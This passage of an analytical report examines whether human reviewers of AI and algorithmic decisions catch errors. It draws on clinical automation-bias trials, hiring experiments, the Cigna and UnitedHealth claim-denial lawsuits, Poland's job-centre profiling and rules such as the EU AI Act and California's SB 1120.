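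The General Data Protection Regulation gives this idea some legal force by limiting solely automated decisions. Green, citing the legal scholar Aziz Huq, nevertheless accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. The case for one is strong in sentencing or child custody, where people disagree about values as well as facts. It is much weaker for a retinal photograph, since most patients presumably want to know whether their eyes are healthy and care less about who examined the image. A strict right could also hurt a patient who could get a result from software today but would have to wait until next month for a doctor.

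Someone who is owed a human decision is owed one made by a person who has considered the case. If a benefits officer signs every automated refusal without considering the claim, the claimant has not received such a decision. If we accept this reply to the second objection, reviewers must therefore do more than many oversight rules require.

A more modest right is to be told who or what made the decision. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a student note in the Michigan Law Review, proposes that doctors tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Patients would not get a veto over the AI or a right to human-only care. Even the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) includes a "Right to Know" and requires patients to acknowledge that an autonomous provider is treating them. Disclosure respects a patient's choice only if another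 provider is available.

### Someone to answer for the harm

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports a related argument about responsibility from the physicians Parsons and Rodman. They acknowledge that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but say it can't accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome of a treatment. A doctor who recommends surgery can consider the patient's fears, and has to face the patient if the operation goes wrong.

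That is a good reason to have an accountable person, though not necessarily one who approves each output. A company can pay compensation, and a regulator can withdraw its licence. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people who use AI to the people who make the choices behind it. This would also answer a worry that the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello raised with Wachter, according to Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). She asked whether it is fair to sue a physician who had learned to trust the software if it was right the last 20 times and is then wrong. Even if a developer pays compensation, patients may still want a particular person to explain what happened.

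### Rare cases and weak checks

Competence tests can also miss problems. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* points out that current benchmarks mostly score isolated predictions on fixed data, so they don't measure how an early decision affects later ones when software works through a case in several steps. Software trained at some hospitals may also fail unexpectedly at others. A supervised period can miss rare failures for the same reason that samples taken after a sale can.

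A human reviewer gives some protection against what the test missed, but only if the reviewer can recognise it. Doctors also see few rare cases, and Emanuel and Baker-Butler estimate that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Wachter co-wrote the licensing proposal with Emanuel but finds Emanuel and Baker-Butler's position too optimistic, because physicians do more than diagnose and choose treatments.

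A poor check is better than none if the software stays the same and the reviewer prevents more harm than they cause. A reviewer who catches one error in five and rarely spoils a correct answer would meet that condition. Green objects that the software may not stay the same. If a hospital buys a tool only because a person is supposed to review its output, patients get a worse tool along with a weak check, and might have been safer with neither.

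Whether people are owed a human decision is a question of values that no experiment will settle, but most of the remaining disagreement is factual. Green and the JAMA article both assume that reviewers are poor at telling wrong output from right. The oversight rules assume that reviewers are good enough at this and have the time and authority to act on the errors they spot. Unless an outsider can find out whether reviewers detect errors and are free to correct them, an agency can't supply the proof that Green demands, and a regulator can't tell whether the software would do better without a reviewer.

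## Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

In experiments, reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes and follow many others. They also change some correct outputs to wrong ones, which can cancel out the benefit of catching mistakes.

### How a second check can add errors

Suppose a system errs in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct outputs. The share of cases that are still wrong after the review is:

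*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases (*e*), and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors (*c*) but spoils 2% of its correct outputs (*w*). In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them but spoils 19 of the 950 correct outputs, which leaves 49 errors, one fewer than without review.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *w* is below *ec*/(1 − *e*). That limit falls quickly as the system improves. These invented figures show the effect for a reviewer who always corrects 40% of errors.

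| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases before review | Errors after review if *w* is 2% | Review helps only if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 136 | 10% |
| 5% | 50 | 49 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 26 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 21 | 0.04% |

The same reviewer would prevent 64 errors when checking the worst of these systems and add about 20 when checking the best. A deployer that knows only the system's accuracy can't tell whether review will help.

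If an uncorrected system error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled output, the limit on *w* is ten times higher. If the system has a 1% error rate, a reviewer could then spoil up to 4% of correct outputs before review did more harm than good.

Clinicians sometimes reject good advice from AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images alone and then saw the AI's diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. They were right in 379 of the 395 cases where they accepted a recommendation that contradicted their first view, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected one.

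### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can test reviewers directly by planting errors in the system's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

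The physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if the advice did no harm on the others. The software was optional, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

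The result casts doubt on the FDA's Criterion 4, which relies on clinicians having time to review the basis for a recommendation. These physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case and other sources to check, and the errors still hurt their performance. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from receiving bad advice and how much from losing good advice.

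In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by recording each doctor's answer first. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

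In 48 cases the doctor's first answer was right and the software's was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of these cases, or about 65%. That is far from blind trust, but it covers only cases where the doctors already had the right answer. When their first answer was also wrong, they could catch the software's error only by finding the right answer while the software suggested a wrong one.

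In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists assessed the same cases with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 readings. The pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of these and gave the AI's wrong answer in 93. In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without the AI, and in only 12 had they gone from right to wrong, so the figure of 93 overstates automation bias.

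Making the pathologists "aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, would not have helped with those 81 readings, because they didn't know the right answer anyway. To catch those errors, a hospital would need a reviewer with more expertise or with information that the software and the first pathologist lacked.

When reviewers change their minds to agree with an AI, they can also be wrong about as often as they are right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Wrong switches made up about 7% of all assessments, and that share stayed about the same under time pressure, although the experts' estimates were further from the truth. The experiment therefore only partly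 supports the FDA's belief that urgency worsens automation bias.

### The mammography experiment and the value of experience

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

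| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how many errors radiologists miss at work. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the study used no real AI, that nobody's care depended on the answers, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. The radiologists also never rated the images without a suggestion, so some might have got the 12 difficult cases wrong anyway. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

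More recent work supports the finding that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. Inexperienced readers considered 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Very experienced readers considered 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without the AI. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

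This evidence supports Article 26 of the AI Act's requirement that overseers be competent, but it suggests that the competence that protects people is skill at the underlying task. If a hospital treats a junior radiologist as competent because they have taken a course on AI, its patients are probably not as well protected as they would be with an experienced radiologist.

### When the software misses something

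An error of omission is harder to study because the reviewer has no bad suggestion to reject. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result is consistent with the worry that people stop searching when the software finds nothing.

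Hospitals can also fail to notice that a system misses most cases. In an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays, the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before anyone tested it independently. Sánchez explains that a clinician sees one alert at a time and can't judge how well a model performs across thousands of patients. Missed cases produce no alert, so even a nurse who handled every alert correctly could not have calculated the share the model missed. The duty to monitor performance has to fall on an organisation with the records to do it, as it partly does under Article 26.

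The physician experiments used language models that are no longer current. Newer models should make fewer errors, which lowers *e*. However, the Pakistani researchers planted the errors in their study, and Dratsch and colleagues made up the suggestions in theirs, so those results depend mainly on how people respond to wrong answers rather than on the model. It is less clear whether *c* has changed. If newer models mostly fail on cases that doctors also find hard, reviewers may now catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

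### Are people and AI better together?

Reviewers can miss many errors and still do better with AI than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

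AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the three researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. But the pattern matches the analysis the researchers did earlier by hand, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In that analysis, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23. The two analyses have almost no studies in common, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one generation of AI.

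Both sides of the dispute over human review can cite these figures. A company that compares radiologists with and without its software, as the FDA's rule for detection aids allows, will often find an improvement. Emanuel and the other advocates of autonomous medical AI can reply that the software might have done better alone. The right comparison is with the care the patient would otherwise get. If that is an unaided doctor, a doctor using the software is usually an improvement, even if another arrangement would be better still.

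The 2024 analysis also helps explain when review works. The combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on tasks where people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier experiment, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

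| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In 1,000 cases of either task, the AI alone would make 270 errors. If people checked its work, the total would rise to 310 for hotel reviews and fall to 100 for bird classifications. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, an overseer who was useful when a hospital bought its software could become a hindrance once updates improve the software, even if their skill hasn't declined.

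Doctors' results with language models have improved since the first trials. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. But doctors working with the AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Written cases, like exam questions, may favour the software.

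### Advice and conversation

How people use the software may matter as much as how good they are at the task. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Their accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 points with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model that did worse alone than the average person. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone.

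Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and its explanation but couldn't ask it questions. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people working alone.

This is encouraging for products that let a reviewer ask questions, but discouraging for those that show a verdict above an "accept" button. But the two experiments used different questions, participants and AI systems, so they don't prove that conversation caused the difference in results. Most participants were also not professionals doing their own job. Article 14 requires that overseers can interpret the output, but a provider could comply with a fixed explanation that reviewers can't ask questions about.

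### Overseers in hiring and lending

Researchers can usually establish the correct diagnosis in medicine, but in hiring an overseer also has to notice unfairness. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals notice it, and Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

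Researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would perform. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

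About a third of the professionals decided without AI recommendations. Another third had recommendations from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest had recommendations from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also warned people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These overseers had an explanation and a warning, much as Article 14 calls for.

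Professionals followed the generic model, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, but those who used the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the bias over nationality.

Yet the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the models partly to suit their own preferences, but still followed them enough for the generic model's bias to affect the result.

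A warning about relying too much on AI doesn't address recruiters' own biases, and it might even encourage a biased recruiter to overrule a fair recommendation. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI, which the Act doesn't provide. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring outcomes.

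An important limitation of the experiment is that the generic model was also more accurate in the researchers' tests, at 91% against 85% for hiring, so professionals whose pay depended on performance had a reason to follow it. A real recruiter would have more to lose from discriminating. The models were much simpler than today's language models, but a tool that ranks CVs may still show a recruiter the same kind of grade and reasons. The study is the closest test so far of the role the Act gives someone overseeing a hiring tool, and its results give little reason to think that a person will reliably prevent discrimination.

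### Do explanations help?

Chanda and colleagues came close to testing the assumption behind Criterion 4 by asking their physicians whether each of CORA's citations supported its answer.

Physicians who had the right answer were much less likely to keep it when CORA's wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to support it. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

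These are small numbers, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Citations were also useful overall, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most of the physicians saw support and on 65.8% of the others. A company could fairly use this to argue for showing its sources. But the study also shows that a product could meet Criterion 4 and mislead doctors precisely because they had checked the basis for its advice.

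Research on AI explanations in general is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory, and it doesn't show whether people caught more errors. Sánchez warns that many explanations are approximations that software produces after making a prediction. They can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

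People may not learn from experience either. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after using it repeatedly and being told how it worked. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports a similar problem among physicians. They treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as either highly sensitive to a treatment or not. The physicians struggled to learn that the treatment worked equally well for both groups, even though they could see the results.

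### Training and warnings

All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. The course didn't make them immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Employers have little evidence that a short AI literacy course will protect patients, but the trial doesn't justify abandoning training.

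A more specific warning has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of one, in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated each score by averaging ratings from three different language models.

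The group with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The trial tested both parts of the warning together and can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause because it marked for physicians which recommendation to doubt, while the banner was only a general warning that people tend to over-rely on AI.

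This result strengthens Laux and Ruschemeier's argument that providers should have to do more than issue a notice, because a provider can no longer easily claim that no practical measure is available. But three other AI models did much of the checking in this trial. If they made the same mistake as the first model, they could give a wrong diagnosis a green light and make the doctor more confident in it.

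Choosing the right reviewers might also help. In Riedl and Weidmann's experiment with one-way advice, people differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier mention that one common way to reduce bias is to test people for susceptibility to it before selecting them. An employer could adapt this by giving candidates for an oversight role some cases with planted errors and enough correct ones to identify people who reject everything.

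### Does using AI make reviewers worse?

A reviewer who starts out good at catching mistakes may lose that skill. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed *without* AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

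In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference of six patients in every 100 remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Sánchez considers this an early signal and doubts that it establishes a loss of skill. The study wasn't randomized, so the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. Seasonal changes or other trends could also have contributed to the decline. The study doesn't show whether the decline lasts or occurs in other specialties. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, found that few studies mentioned loss of skill and that none had systematically tested for it by following clinicians over time.

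Even if the decline is real, patients might still benefit from the software. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor who always uses the software could find more adenomas than before, even after becoming worse at finding them without it. The lost skill would matter when the software was unavailable, or when the doctor had to find something it had missed.

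Oversight depends on that second ability. In the formula, *c* would fall the longer someone worked with the system, while the hospital would record them as a qualified and increasingly experienced overseer. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but doesn't explicitly require deployers to test whether they can still do the task unaided. The World Medical Association's proposal for periodic practice without the software is therefore sensible, even though the evidence for a lasting loss of ability is still weak.

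### What went right in breast screening

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, which suggests that the lighter workload did not lead radiologists to miss more cancers.

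Large screening programmes elsewhere also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, while about the same share of women had to return for more tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false positives fell. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* covered 10,889 women in Scotland. Routine screening found 106 cancers, and AI helped find 11 more.

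MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women received treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them. Its overall results, like the reader studies the FDA accepts, don't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. The results are compatible with the laboratory evidence of automation bias, but they show that the bias need not outweigh the AI's benefits.

Several features of these programmes probably helped. In MASAI, the software sorted the scans, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that higher-risk scans went to two radiologists and the others to one. Radiologists therefore spent more of their time on scans where a second opinion was most likely to matter. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, although that association doesn't prove cause. Sánchez suggests another reason,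 that a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it. Checking a written diagnosis, by contrast, takes much of the reasoning needed to make one.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists while they read the scans, so the AI couldn't influence their first readings. If the software's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when no radiologist had selected it, which meant that no radiologist could dismiss the AI's warning alone.

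That second protection addresses a problem seen in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026). A human second reader followed an AI first reader and missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. The AI had also missed the cancer in 32 of those. In the other 13, the AI had correctly marked the cancer and the human reader rejected the finding.

The World Medical Association's requirement that a physician review every output would allow either arrangement, as long as a physician had the final say. So would Article 14, which lets providers choose measures that suit the risk. The screening studies suggest that before a hospital relies on anyone to correct the software, it should decide which cases need a second person and whether that person should see the AI's answer first.

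## Do reviewers have the time, authority and incentive to disagree?

In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist looked at every scan. By contrast, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly signed denials of more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 without opening the patients' files.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published that account in 2023, based on internal records and interviews with former staff. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the diagnosis listed. If not, it marks the claim for denial. A medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the insurer, then signs the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The average was 1.2 seconds per claim.

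One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the doctor had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, that would have left less than ten seconds per claim on average.

On this account, lack of information was a more basic failure than lack of time. Even with an hour for each claim, a doctor could not have caught a mistake without seeing the patient's records. The medical directors also had an incentive to work quickly, because Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

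The savings seem to have depended on doctors not properly reviewing each claim. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, expecting to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A proper review by a doctor could have cost more than each denial saved.

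Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, including some for unneeded or harmful care. Reading the file would change nothing if those denials were always right, but Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records, so access to the file isn't always enough to correct a wrong denial.

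Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews take place after treatment, nobody is refused care. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal employee benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

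No court has decided whose account is right. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled only on whether the lawsuit could continue, assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The health plan required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courthouse News reports that he let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty proceed but dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. In August, the parties asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action were already due to run until February 2027.

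### UnitedHealth's forecasts and the staff who use them

UnitedHealth's nH Predict is a harder case, because the company says doctors make every denial and don't rely on the software. The tool compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate, among other things, how long that patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. The industry critic Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family then paid for his care for nearly a year until he died. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage.

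UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of who can approve and deny care at its subsidiary naviHealth. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only the roughly 122 medical directors can deny it, after an individual review under Medicare's criteria. Coordinators use nH Predict to help set when they will next check whether a patient still needs the facility, although the company says they choose the final date themselves.

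Even on that account, the software can affect *when* a doctor considers ending a patient's coverage. A patient whose case reaches the doctor on day 19 might lose coverage that day, while a similar patient whose next check is on day 25 would keep it at least six days longer.

The coordinators' incentives therefore matter even though coordinators can't deny care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. Such a target would leave a coordinator almost no room for judgement if it applied to each patient, but more if it applied to the average across many patients. The lawsuit also alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model, according to Star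 Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

UnitedHealth offered to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied, but argued that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant. The magistrate judge disagreed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records on evaluation, pay and discipline for both groups. The order does not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

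Two widely quoted figures don't settle that either. According to a Senate report cited in the order, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The insurer brought in the company and the tool together, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone. The other figure is a supposed 90% error rate, which Potter explains is the lawsuit's figure for the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 10,000 patients received denials, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win, but this wouldn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

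In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrode them, but kept the claims that UnitedHealthcare broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court has since extended one of the deadlines.

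Both lawsuits now depend largely on what the insurers promised in their plan documents. If an insurer made no such promise, its members might have no similar claim, no matter how little its doctors reviewed.

### Poland's job centres

Public officials with the power to overrule software can also hardly ever use it. In 2014, Polish labour offices began using a questionnaire and a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the program rated as furthest from finding work, could get very little.

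Clerks could change the profile, but they had questioned fewer than one in 100 of the program's decisions, Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher who studied the system, wrote for AlgorithmWatch in 2019. The clerks said they lacked time to consider the details and feared repercussions from their supervisors, and some believed the process was objective.

The clerks' explanations are better evidence than the low override rate that the review was nominal, because they point to a lack of time and of real authority. The override rate could be low because the program was usually right. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 for a different reason, which was that the rules on what data it used should have been in a statute. The government abandoned the system the following year.

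### What 96 seconds allows

Suppose a reviewer has to decide 300 cases in an eight-hour day. That leaves 96 seconds for each, or 84 after an hour of breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, one person can review 96 cases in eight hours, so the employer needs more than three reviewers for the work it has given to one.

The average time per case can be misleading, because not every case needs the same attention. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of 270 simple cases has fourteen and a half minutes for each of the other 30. This could work well if something reliably identifies the 30 difficult cases, as risk scores helped to do in Swedish breast screening. But when all the denials in a batch look alike, the reviewer can't tell which ones need more time.

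Disagreeing also often takes longer than agreeing. If a reviewer has to spend four minutes writing reasons for each override, 30 overrides take two hours and reduce the average time left to examine a case from 96 seconds to 72. Requiring reasons only for disagreement gives a busy reviewer a motive to agree, even if the employer never mentions targets.

### Would the existing rules have prevented this?

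Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have "authority" and "support", and professional codes make licensed reviewers responsible for their decisions. Here is how each might have applied if both had covered all three cases.

| Case | What failed | Article 26 | Professional code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, if the reporting is right | Information, time and incentive | Might not apply to a fixed list used for private insurance claims | Could reach the doctors who signed, but not managers without a licence |
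| UnitedHealth, if the allegations are true | Authority and incentive | Could help, since staff who risk dismissal for disagreeing lack real authority | Would support a nurse's objection but not protect the nurse's job |
| Polish labour offices | Time and authority | Fits best, since fear of supervisors undermines authority and too little time suggests poor support | None for clerks without a professional licence |

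Cigna's system might not count as AI under the Act, whose recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act's high-risk entry on health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims. A separate entry on public benefits decisions could cover a private insurer that makes them on a government's behalf, as UnitedHealth does for Medicare.

FDA labelling would have made no difference in any of these cases. The 21st Century Cures Act removed administrative software, including software that determines eligibility for health benefits, from the definition of a device. Even for a product that is a device, a label with instructions to consider the patient's circumstances can't make the doctor's employer allow time for it.

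### Laws written for insurers

California responded more directly with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Under this law, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Regulators can inspect the software, which may not base its determination solely on data about a group of patients.

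SB 1120 therefore regulates what the reviewer considers as well as who signs. It applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that a system like PxDx isn't an algorithm. A reviewer who denies a claim in 1.2 seconds without opening the patient's medical history hasn't considered it, so that denial would plainly break the law, but a denial after a 96-second review would be much harder to challenge.

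The law does not set a minimum review time, limit the number of cases or ban ranking reviewers by speed. California reasonably sets deadlines for these decisions, since patients are waiting. An insurer could comply with both the law and the deadlines by hiring more doctors or by hurrying the ones it has.

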